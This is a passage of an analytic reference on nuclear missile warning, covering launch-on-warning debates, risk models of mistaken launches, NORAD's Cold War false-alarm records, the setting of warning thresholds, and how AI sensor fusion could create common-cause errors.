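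Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) address machine learning more directly in *Prove It Before You Use It*. They imagine a warning operator in 2028 who can no longer check the raw sensor data behind an alarm. They also warn that simulated training data would be only as good as the intelligence on foreign missiles used to create it. A program trained too heavily on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

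They propose "decide under attack", an idea they credit to James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike. Forces would carry it out even if the president died or lost contact with them, but the president could cancel it if the warning proved false. This is a smaller change than the Union of Concerned Scientists wants, since missiles could stay ready to fire and the president could still give an order based on sensor evidence.

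The delay adds one more safeguard. If cancellation failed one time in 100, mistaken strikes would be 100 times rarer, provided presidents were no more willing to order a delayed strike than an immediate one. They might well be more willing, knowing they could cancel it. Falcone and colleagues also concede that an enemy could fake a warning on several systems and then disrupt communications, causing a false alarm and a failed cancellation together. They expect the delay and alternative communication links to help, since a false attack would not have destroyed those links.

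These proposals are still being made. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) lists moving away from prompt retaliation among the steps nuclear-armed states should take as they adopt AI.

### A model of mistaken launches

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated how often a false alarm would lead the United States or Russia to launch. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through the events that must combine to cause it.

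False alarms in the model arrive at random, at a steady average rate. Each then has to pass two filters, because officers must refer it to the national leader and the leader must decide to launch. In calm periods, the rate of mistaken launches from ordinary false alarms is:

Launches per year = *x* × *p*₁ × *p*₂

Here *x* is the number of false alarms a year that reach a threat assessment conference, *p*₁ is the chance that officers escalate one to a missile attack conference, and *p*₂ is the chance that the leader then launches. For *x*, Barrett and colleagues used US records from 1977 to 1983, when there were zero or two threat assessment conferences a year.

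More alarms can become dangerous in a crisis. Even a missile display conference, the lowest level, can be dangerous if officers cannot resolve it before the leader must decide. If resolving one takes *y* minutes on average and the leader has *w* minutes, the chance that it is still unresolved after that time is e^(−*w*/*y*). With a typical *y* of 3.5 minutes, a leader with 16 minutes would face about 1% of these alarms unresolved. A leader with no time, as might happen if a nearby submarine launched a missile, would face all of them unresolved. This is largely why crises account for about half the estimated risk, although they make up less than 0.2% of the time in the model.

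The June 2013 preprint gives these yearly probabilities of a mistaken launch by either country:

| Assumption | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm or crisis | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The first range runs from one mistaken launch in 5,000 years to one in 14 years. The historical record hardly narrows this range, because 37 years without a mistaken launch can rule out only a yearly risk above about 8%.

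Much of the result depends on *p*₂, the chance that a leader launches. Barrett and colleagues began by treating all values of *p*₂ as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. For calm periods, they had one relevant case, from 1995, when Russian radar mistook a Norwegian rocket for a possible attack and Russia did not launch. Updating on that case gives the density 2(1 − *p*₂), with an average of one in three. They had no case from a crisis, so the average for crises stayed at one in two. If the chance were one in 100 in both situations, and nothing else in the model changed, the mean risk would fall from 2% a year to about 0.05%, or about one mistaken launch in 2,000 years.

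People who knew the system have disagreed about how likely a false alarm is to lead to a launch. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in 1980 that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information, according to a memo quoted by Time. His assurance is less comforting if a false alarm looks unambiguous. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that General Lee Butler, who led Strategic Air Command in the early 1990s, described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch".

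When false alarms become less frequent, the estimated risk falls by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms. If officers have dismissed 30 alarms without escalating any, the method gives an average chance of one in 32 that they will escalate the next. If they have dismissed only 15, it gives one in 17. With half as many alarms, each estimated to be nearly twice as likely to be escalated, the total estimated risk is almost unchanged. The estimated chance per alarm rises only because fewer alarms provide less evidence about the officers. If new software halved false alarms and everyone behaved the same way, the actual risk from those alarms would still halve.

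More time to decide has a larger effect. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If each country secretly lowered its alert level half the time, the median risk would fall to 0.5%.

The model also assumes that Russia responds to warnings much as the United States does. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives reason to doubt this. After a warning, Soviet leaders could issue a preliminary command that made a launch order possible, but they would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use after reliable data on a missile launch. Podvig thinks this wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain and that the basic procedure has probably not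 changed. If so, the model overstates the Russian share of the risk.

### The case for keeping the option

The model by Barrett and colleagues leaves out the possibility that ending launch on warning might make a deliberate attack more likely. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), where they did the work, calls for assessing such effects before recommending even the submarine and alert changes.

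Silo missiles sit at known locations, so an enemy that expected them to stay there might hope to destroy most of them and escape the worst of the retaliation. If the missiles can be launched on warning, the enemy risks hitting empty silos. Having this option also puts a leader under less pressure to fire first in a crisis for fear of losing the missiles. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* reports that some Russian analysts favor launch on warning because their forces might not survive a first strike.

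US officials also fear a "re-alerting race", in which two countries that had taken their missiles off alert rush to restore them during a crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that nobody would need to re-alert missiles if the war plans no longer included launch on warning. However, crews might be able to reset the safety switches on every silo missile in about half a day, and a rival could not easily check the switches. The rival might therefore fear a race even if the United States did not intend to start one.

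Defenders add that having the option to launch on warning never forces a president to use it. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review says that the United States does not rely on launching under attack and that its forces can withstand an initial strike. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, which argues for keeping land-based missiles, the defense consultant Huessy says that "our forces are postured so we can always wait".

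The known record supports them up to a point. Hart and Goldwater found in their 1980 Senate report that no missile attack conference had ever taken place, and Barrett and colleagues knew of none in the United States by 2013. More than 40 years after the Senate report, Huessy writes that nobody he has spoken to knows of a threat conference at which a president had to consider using a nuclear weapon. Huessy's account is secondhand, and NORAD has not published false alarm figures since the mid-1980s. Even if no such conference took place in the 37 years to 2012, that would show only that they happen less often than once every 12 years.

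If US forces can always wait, the benefit of launching on warning is unclear. For *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT simulated Russian attacks on 400 US silos. About 100 to 200 US missiles survived, even though every Russian missile worked perfectly. Montoya and Kemp estimate that a US strike on warning would aim 300 of its 400 missiles at Russian nuclear forces, leaving 100 for other targets. An all-out Russian attack would leave 102 US missiles, which could cover those other targets, and most of the Russian nuclear forces would already have fired. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles. These numbers could change, since the treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026.

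Defenders of launch on warning can reply that deterrence depends on what an attacker fears, not only on how many missiles survive. Podvig quotes a US policy document that says the ability to launch on warning "complicates Russian assessments of war outcomes". The Soviet Union's practice was to wait for explosions before launching, but it never explained this to the United States, so the practice doesn't settle whether an openly declared policy of waiting would deter an attack.

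A rough calculation shows how much deterrence launch on warning would have to provide to justify its risk. Suppose that a deliberate attack would come once a century if neither country could launch on warning, and that a mistaken launch would be equally harmful. At the model's median risk of 0.9% a year, launch on warning would have to prevent at least 90% of those attacks. At the bottom of the range, 0.02%, preventing 2% would be enough. At the mean of 2%, even preventing all of them would not be enough. The claim that no error rate is low enough therefore holds only if launch on warning deters almost no attacks, or if nobody can show that the risk is near the bottom of the range.

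### Whether better warning encourages prompt launch

Better AI could make leaders more willing to rely on launch on warning. Podvig argues that a system's rare false alarms are more dangerous when leaders trust it, and that leaders may enter a crisis more readily if they believe good warning will help them manage it. Faster software could also make a launch possible where there is now no time for one. In Marsh's timeline, a president has at most three minutes to respond to a submarine's missile. Saving three minutes in detection and assessment would raise that limit to six.

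There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Reliable evidence that no attack is under way could calm a leader who was considering firing first. Software that halved the average time to resolve an alarm, from 3.5 minutes to 1.75, would cut the share still unresolved after 16 minutes from 1% to about 0.01%, though this would make no difference to a leader who had no time to wait. Poor warning is also dangerous. A specialist quoted by Shipler (2022) fears that if Russia's leaders could not assess an attack, they would give field commanders advance authority to launch. Podvig answers that a country can do without early warning if its plans for retaliation do not depend on it.

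The first US warning radars gave bombers time to escape from the ground, so after a series of accidents the United States could stop keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. But they also allowed it to put land-based missiles on alert in 1962. The Soviet Union later built warning radars and satellites but still planned to wait for explosions before launching. Testing warning software therefore cannot by itself show whether the software would make a mistaken launch less likely, because that also depends on what the war plan allows leaders to do with the extra time.

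## How often have missile warning systems raised false alarms?

All four views depend on how often warning systems make mistakes, and past alarms give some evidence of that rate. The best public figures are yearly counts from NORAD, which Marsh took from a February 1984 Air Force letter.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
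|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

### What NORAD counted

The table records conference calls, which may or may not have followed a mistake. Hart and Goldwater, whose Senate report gives the same figures for 1979, explain that officers held routine conferences for events other than threatening or ambiguous launches, such as a sensor picking up a natural heat source or engineers repositioning a sensor in a way that could produce odd readings. Harmless missile tests probably also led to routine conferences, since Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) describes the Pentagon opening a missile display conference when NORAD's sensors detected a launch. Officers held the other missile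 display conferences because a detection might have been a threat to North America.

People often quote a total of 20,784 "false indications" of missile attack from 1977 to 1984. This appears to be the number of routine conferences. Marsh's table ends in 1983 and lists 17,796 of them, so the total would imply 2,988 in 1984, a plausible number given the years before. If this inference is right, the total consists mostly of natural events, sensor adjustments and harmless launches that nobody took for an attack. The 999 conferences on possible threats, about one every two and a half days, are a better measure of how often officers had something to worry about.

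Conferences on possible threats became six times as frequent between 1977 and 1983, but not necessarily because the system got worse. Marsh gives three other reasons: more sensitive sensors had come into service and needed calibration, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference.

Six threat assessment conferences in seven years is a rate of about 0.9 a year. If they occurred at random at a steady rate, the 95% range for that rate would be from about one every three years to nearly two a year. But the rate probably wasn't steady, because all six took place from 1978 to 1980. If the rate had stayed at two a year, the chance of none in the next three years would have been about one in 400.

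NORAD had fixed some faults by then, but it had also changed its procedures. Marsh explains that if a sensor site did not confirm a launch, the commander would now probably stop before calling a threat assessment conference. The same computer fault could therefore happen again without adding to the count.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

Marsh does not give separate causes for the two threat assessment conferences in 1978. The next four conferences are well documented, as are four lesser incidents from the same period.

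| Date | What the system reported | Cause | Highest conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | A missile from a submarine off Oregon | Radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile | Threat assessment |
| November 9, 1979 | About 1,400 missiles | Simulated attack entered the live system, through human error, computer error or both | Threat assessment |
| March 5, 1980 | One target | Software treated a simulated target as real | Missile display |
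| March 6, 1980 | Test data labeled as real | Operator put a switch in the wrong position | Missile display |
| March 15, 1980 | A missile that might reach North America | Real Soviet training launch with an uncertain path | Threat assessment |
| May 28, 1980 | Thousands of missiles, for a few seconds | Computer fault, probably a failed chip | None reported |
| June 3, 1980 | Two missiles, then hundreds or thousands | Same computer fault | Threat assessment |
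| June 6, 1980 | About 2,000 missiles | Same computer fault | Missile display |

The October alarm was a sensor error. A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, used to detect missiles launched from submarines, picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported a launch and a point of impact. The Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". A similar error occurred in October 1960, when a new radar warning station in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack.

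In March 1980 the sensors detected real missiles when Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in training. Early in a flight, the computer can predict only a range of possible impact points, which warning officers call a threat fan. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. (Odom mentions two missiles rather than four.) Officers called a threat assessment conference, which ended after five minutes when they established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Odom thought they might have avoided the conference but were prudent to call it.

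The cause of the November alarm is less certain than most accounts suggest. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack and the data somehow reached the live warning display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that engineers could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

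During the alarm, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test site.

A well-known story about the November 1979 false alarm may actually describe the one on June 3, 1980. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this call in November 1979. But the hour and the numbers better fit the June alarm, when false data appeared at 2:26 a.m. and screens showed 200 missiles and later 2,020. The National Security Archive also quotes Odom as saying he monitored the conference call that night. Gates heard the story from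 Brzezinski and published it in 1996, so one of them may have confused the dates.

Four months after the November alarm, test data again entered the live system, this time twice in two days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), software at a new West Coast radar treated a simulated target as real on March 5. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch incorrectly during a test. A general was monitoring each test, staff recognized both errors immediately, and no forces reacted.

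### The failed chip

The last three incidents came from the equipment that sent NORAD's warnings to other command posts. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a small computer had begun to put 2s at random among the zeros. On May 28, screens at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act.

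On June 3 the screens showed two missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, Strategic Air Command ordered crews to start the bombers' engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screens also showed 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater report that officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the attacks shown differed between command posts. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that no attack was under way.

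NORAD's screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles, so its officers could not see what had alarmed everyone else.

On June 6 NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings came back. A program that was supposed to catch the error did not, and bomber crews started their engines again. Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper, attributes the false warnings to a bad chip, which cost 46 cents. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again, so the exact cause remains slightly uncertain.

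GAO, Congress's audit office, attributed the November and June alarms to procedural errors and too few software checks on outgoing warnings in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD added checks, stopped using blank attack warnings to test the lines, and installed a screen that showed its officers what they were sending.

GAO made two errors that matter for counting incidents. It lists June 6 as a threat assessment conference, which would make three in 1980, but the incident stayed below that level according to both the Pentagon's account and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day. GAO also blames the Mount Hebo radar for the March alarm in one passage, although its own list links that radar to the October 1979 alarm. Marsh writes that in every case the sensor site had no sign of a launch. That cannot be true of October 1979,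 when the radar reported one, or of March 1980, when the missiles were real.

### What better detection software could have prevented

Six of the eight incidents began with test data or faulty equipment rather than a sensor's reading of the outside world. A better missile classifier would probably not have prevented any of them. In May and June 1980, the false numbers entered after NORAD's computers had analyzed the sensor data. In the other cases, the data were designed to look like missiles, so a good classifier should have classified them as missiles.

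The proportion is lower among the serious alarms. Of the four that reached a threat assessment conference, two involved judgments that machine learning might improve: telling a falling rocket body from a missile, and predicting where a real missile will land. Software that produced these answers sooner could have made those conferences unnecessary, but two cases are far too few to estimate how many alarms it would prevent.

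Installing new software can also cause the kind of fault behind the other six. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) found that NORAD's programs for missile warning, air defense and other tasks were so entangled that many software changes took 18 to 24 months. The Air Force said this complexity made changes riskier. An AI component that developers retrain every year would need frequent testing and new connections to old equipment, and each connection is another place where test data could be mistaken for real data.

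The six incidents also differ from the other two in scale. The radar error of October 1979 and the Soviet launch of March 1980 each produced one apparent threat, while three of the computer faults and the November simulation showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. Marsh writes that a massive launch is easier to judge because it strongly indicates a real attack. That is reasonable for sensor errors, since a reflection or debris rarely looks like 2,000 missiles, but a corrupted message can show 2,000 as easily as two. An AI trained to treat large raids as more credible would need a way to check that sensors had detected them, as the officers did in June 1980.

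Officials disagreed about how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war. Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that US forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions fit the known facts, because crews prepared bombers for take-off but nobody came close to deciding to use nuclear weapons.

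According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The table allows a rough estimate of the chance of the first. With 149 conferences on possible threats in 1980, a 32-minute fault like that of June 3 had about a 1% chance of overlapping with the start of a conference, if the fault and the conferences were unrelated.

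### Soviet and Russian alarms

No Soviet or Russian counterpart to NORAD's table is public, so the two best-known cases cannot be turned into a rate. In the 1983 alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed, a satellite mistook sunlight reflected from cloud tops for missile launches. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that Petrov decided after five minutes that the warning was probably false. Otherwise, his superiors would have reported it to the military's general staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Petrov told journalists much of this story years later, whereas American officials described their alarms in memos written within days.

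PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* compares four alarms, two American, one Soviet and one Russian. In three of them, including the 1995 radar alarm over a Norwegian research rocket, officers decided not to respond after satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. In the fourth, in 1983, the satellites gave the false warning. Since satellites and radar have each produced a false warning, these cases support checking one against the other.

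Both cases were sensor errors, unlike most of the American incidents. Soviet computers may have been more reliable, or Soviet sensors less reliable, or the computer faults may simply have stayed secret.

### The record after 1983

Marsh wrote in March 1985 that no false alarms had occurred since 1980. Six months later, Bowsher told Congress that "false events have not stopped". The two statements are compatible because Marsh counted only alarms that led to a threat assessment conference, while Bowsher meant false reports in general. The nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair, also cited by the National Security Archive, wrote in the 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without causing alerts.

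Some later alarms became public because many people heard them. In December 2020, the command post at Ramstein Air Base in Germany warned personnel to take cover after learning of a missile launch. The launch was real but part of a training exercise, and the base withdrew the warning within minutes. As in March 1980, the difficulty was judging whether a real missile was a threat.

No series has been published since NORAD's, so nobody outside government can say whether such events have become more or less common. The satellites, radars and computers have also changed since 1983. The old rate of about one threat assessment conference a year is therefore a poor baseline for a new AI system.

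### Why the counts contain no misses

NORAD's figures don't cover missed detections, because officers held a conference only after a sensor or computer had reported something. NORAD did not keep full records of false data from its own equipment before June 1980, although its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that such faults might occur two or three times a year.

In the 1984 letter that led to GAO's 1986 report, Representative Jack Brooks complained of both false alerts and the system's inability "to accurately detect and identify real threats". GAO's unclassified report gives no missed-detection rate, but it does say that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts processed data differently, so they could produce different estimates of the size of the same attack.

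False alarms might also cause officers to miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" on June 3 after officers had decided that the data were wrong. They asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began during the search for the source of the false alarm. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one.

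Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command was supposed to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. After the false alarms that month, the officer first had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors under most conditions. That check would have kept the bombers' engines off on both June 3 and June 6, but in a real attack it would use up some of the few minutes the crews had to escape.

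## Where should the warning threshold be set?

After June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officers needed more evidence before they could order crews to start the bombers' engines. The amount of evidence required is a threshold, and the best threshold depends on the sensors, how likely an attack was before the warning, and how harmful a false alarm or a missed attack would be.

### A rule based on costs

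Let *p* be the probability of an attack before anyone sees the sensor data. Let *F* be the harm a false alarm does compared with correctly staying silent, and *M* the harm a miss does compared with a timely report. Suppose that an officer who has seen the data puts the probability of an attack at *q*. Reporting an attack then has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *qM*. The officer should report if silence would cost more, which means that *q*/(1 − *q*) is greater than *F*/*M*. By Bayes' theorem, *q*/(1 − *q*) equals the odds before the data, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The officer should therefore report an attack when:

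Likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [*F*/*M*]

The table applies this rule to a system that decides every ten minutes, using two attack rates and two invented cost ratios. The first ratio might suit an alarm that only starts bomber engines, and the second an alarm that could lead a president to launch. The last two columns use the bell curves from the start of this reference, in which scores center on 0 without an attack and on 4 with one, so the likelihood ratio at a score *s* is e^(4*s* − 8).

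| Cost of a false alarm | Assumed attack rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Score needed | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 of a miss | Once in 100 years | 5,300 | 4.1 | 44% |
| 1/1,000 of a miss | Once a year | 53 | 3.0 | 84% |
| 10 times a miss | Once in 100 years | 53 million | 6.4 | 0.7% |
| 10 times a miss | Once a year | 530,000 | 5.3 | 10% |

The first cost ratio justifies acting on a 0.1% chance of attack, while the second requires a 91% chance. This detector is too weak to be useful at the 91% standard, because in calm years a threshold high enough to meet it would miss more than 99% of attacks. An alarm from the better system described earlier, with a likelihood ratio of 990,000, could justify starting engines at any time but would meet the 91% standard only in a crisis. If radar confirmation multiplied that likelihood ratio by 980, the alarm would meet the standard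 in calm years too.

Engineers often use the Neyman–Pearson criterion instead. They fix the highest false alarm rate they will accept, then set the threshold to detect as many attacks as possible within that limit. This requires no estimate of *p* or of the harm each kind of error would cause, and testers can check the false alarm rate in peacetime unless it is too low to measure.

But a fixed false alarm rate still implies a judgment about how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If engineers allowed the bell-curve detector one false alarm per million decisions, its threshold would be 4.75, where the likelihood ratio is about 61,000, and it would detect 23% of attacks. By the cost-based rule, that threshold is right in calm years only if a miss is about 87 times as harmful as a false alarm. In a crisis, with attacks 100 times as likely, it is right only if a false alarm is slightly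 worse than a miss, so an engineer who keeps the threshold fixed unintentionally changes the relative harm assigned to the two errors.

The cost-based rule has the opposite weakness. Its threshold changes with an estimate of *p* that nobody can verify, so a frightened officer could use a high estimate to justify acting on weak evidence. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* raises the question of how much such uncertain estimates should count when an error could start a nuclear war. One compromise is to calculate the threshold for a range of attack rates and fix it before a crisis begins.

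### Why the costs are disputed

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst's decision to warn as depending on the consequences of a false alarm or a missed detection, the time needed to respond, and the analyst's view of what the decision maker would prefer. People disagree about all three factors in nuclear warning.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what leaders would do next, which is the subject of the debate over launch on warning. The harm from a miss is the loss of whatever a timely report would have saved. If submarines and many silo missiles would survive an attack anyway, the United States might lose its bombers and perhaps its leaders after a miss, but it could still retaliate. According to the National Security Archive (2019), war planners also wanted to strike Soviet and Chinese missile and air bases, which they classed as "time urgent" targets,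 as soon as warning arrived. If the report came late, the weapons at those bases might already have left.

A low detection rate could also make an attack more likely if an enemy learned of it. As War on the Rocks notes, the option of launching under attack deters an enemy only if the enemy expects the United States to detect a first strike. The cost-based rule treats *p* as fixed, so in this case it would set the threshold too high.

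### Two thresholds in use

Strategic Command uses different standards for theater and strategic warning, though the same satellites and ground station in Colorado serve both. In the parts of SI 534-16 that Hayes quotes, theater commanders follow a strategy of "assured" warning. Short-range missiles arrive so quickly that these commanders want the fastest possible report, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". Strategic warning must be "unambiguous".

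The cost-based rule supports this difference. Suppose that in a regional war one missile arrives each day, and that sending troops to shelter for nothing is a hundredth as costly as leaving them exposed. With a decision every ten minutes, a likelihood ratio of just 1.4 would be enough, so crews should report on almost any evidence of a launch. (In practice, troops who took shelter dozens of times a day for nothing would soon stop doing so, which would raise the cost of each false alarm.)

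Because the two standards differ so much, software has to identify the type of missile before anyone can apply the right standard. If it mistook an intercontinental missile for a theater missile, crews could judge a nuclear threat by the looser standard.

The two-action release described earlier is a safeguard on theater reports. U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004) gives the example of pressing the release button twice. One operator can do both, so the second press protects against an accidental press but not a mistaken belief that a launch is real. Each site commander may drop the second press in a crisis or war, so a rate of accidental reports measured in peacetime might not hold in wartime and could differ between sites.

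"Unambiguous" is harder to turn into a threshold. The U.S. Space Force (2022) still uses the word in its directive for space warning units. If it meant a 99.9% probability of attack, and attacks came once a century, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed five billion. The satellite and radar in the earlier example together reach only about 970 million. Hayes considers it misleading, "if not delusional", to design a system on the assumption that its information will be unambiguous.

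*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes a meeting where military officers argued for more than 90 minutes over how to define "unambiguous warning" and got no closer to agreement. Copple argues that waiting for such warning has let attacks succeed. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israel expected 48 hours of clear warning. But Egypt had held large exercises near the border every year, so troop movements there no longer seemed alarming, and Israel began calling up reserves only on the morning of the attack.

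Egypt made the signs of war preparations common in peacetime, which lowered their likelihood ratio. A country could try the same with missile warning by frequently firing large salvos in training. However, Copple's examples concern intelligence about preparations for war, and a government can respond to that by calling up reserves and later reverse the call-up. The examples support acting early on ambiguous evidence when the action does little harm and can be reversed, which is not true of a nuclear launch.

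### Requiring two sensors to agree

Dual phenomenology is also a threshold, but a stricter one than the cost-based rule would set. Under the cost-based rule, an officer would multiply the likelihood ratios from infrared and radar, so very strong infrared evidence could make up for a radar that found nothing. Dual phenomenology doesn't allow this, so it ignores some useful evidence, but it keeps one faulty sensor that shows 2,000 missiles from outweighing another that shows none.

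The rule can work only where both kinds of sensor have coverage. Hayes quotes a scale on which Strategic Command rates a sensor system "green" if it covers at least 75% of the threat area. If infrared and radar each covered exactly 75% of the same area, their coverage might overlap in as little as half of it, and a missile in the other half could not meet the rule.

Marsh calculated how rarely two separate false alarms would coincide. From NORAD's six threat assessment conferences, she took a combined rate of one false alarm a year for satellites and radars, and she assumed that alarms were independent and came at random. Since crews need at least three of an ICBM's 30 minutes to carry out a launch order, the second false alarm would have to come within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of this is:

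27 / (365 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.000051

At one false alarm a year, a coincidence would occur about once in 19,467 years. For a submarine's missile, the window is nine minutes, and a coincidence would occur about once in 58,400 years. If the president were willing to launch on one kind of sensor alone, a single false alarm would be enough, and Marsh expected about one a year.

Marsh regarded 19,467 years as a minimum, because her combined rate includes pairs of false alarms from the same kind of sensor. If half the alarms came from satellites and half from radars, only half of the coincidences would involve both, and the figure would double to about 39,000 years. The two sensors would also have to show roughly the same launch and impact points. She concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident if it required warnings from both kinds of sensor.

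### When one cause affects both sensors

Marsh's result depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. Suppose that some share of false alarms strike both sensors through a common cause. At one false alarm a year, these add directly to the rate of double alarms:

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Average time between double false alarms |
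|---|---|
| None | 19,467 years |
| 0.01% | 6,600 years |
| 0.1% | 950 years |
| 1% | 100 years |
| 10% | 10 years |

If 1% of false alarms have a common cause, the wait falls to about a century, and independent coincidences hardly matter. Ruling out a share that large with 95% confidence would require about 300 false alarms with no common cause, which would take 300 years to accumulate at Marsh's rate. Testers could collect 300 false tracks within days, but most of those would come from weak signals, which may not share causes in the same way as the rare alarms that reach senior officers.

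The Cold War alarms are a reason to doubt that the share was tiny. Of the four well-documented threat assessment conferences behind Marsh's rate, two began with simulated data or a computer fault. Barrett points out that dual phenomenology cannot screen out false alarms that arise outside the sensors, as in 1980. It also cannot screen out a harmless launch that both sensors detect correctly. In June 1980, officers knew the warning was false because they could still look at the satellite and radar data separately.

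A single AI model that combined infrared and radar data could create a common cause of error even if both sensors worked perfectly. For example, if radar confirmed almost every real launch in the training data, the model might learn that a certain infrared signal is enough by itself. It could then report 99% confidence when the radar had found nothing. The officer would see one number and might assume that both sensors supported it.

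A model could also use the infrared detection to decide where the radar should look and how weak an echo to accept there. Suppose this raised the chance that the radar confirms a false alarm from one in 1,000 to one in ten. In the earlier example, a radar confirmation in calm years raised the probability of attack from 16% to 99.5%. The same confirmation would now raise the probability only to 65%, although officers would still see two sensors agree.

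A model that combines sensor data early can average out noise, detect launches that look doubtful to each sensor alone, and keep working if one sensor fails. Designers could keep much of that benefit by using such a model at the lower stages, where operators look for possible launches, and separate programs for the final confirmation. Those programs would also need separate training data, or they could learn the same mistake.

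### China's approach to false alarms

China may be choosing to combine sensor data rather than require dual phenomenology, meaning agreement between two independent kinds of sensor. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an April analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, judge that China probably does not require such agreement before a nuclear counterstrike, although it has the equipment to do so. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China operates large warning radars and infrared satellites meant to allow a counterstrike before an enemy's first strike lands.

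Richter and Tom base their judgment mainly on Chinese military writing. Researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army, including some at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, have studied how to merge data from several sensors into one assessment, sometimes with AI. After a program merges the data, operators may be unable to trace the assessment back to individual sensors. A 2020 Chinese military textbook stresses rapid response and barely mentions false alarms. An earlier review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that Chinese writers worried mainly about misses, unlike American military analysts.

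A country that has long had a small nuclear force has reason to worry more about misses than about false alarms, because one undetected attack could destroy much of that force. Some Chinese experts have also studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and in a military newspaper one cited the alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation.

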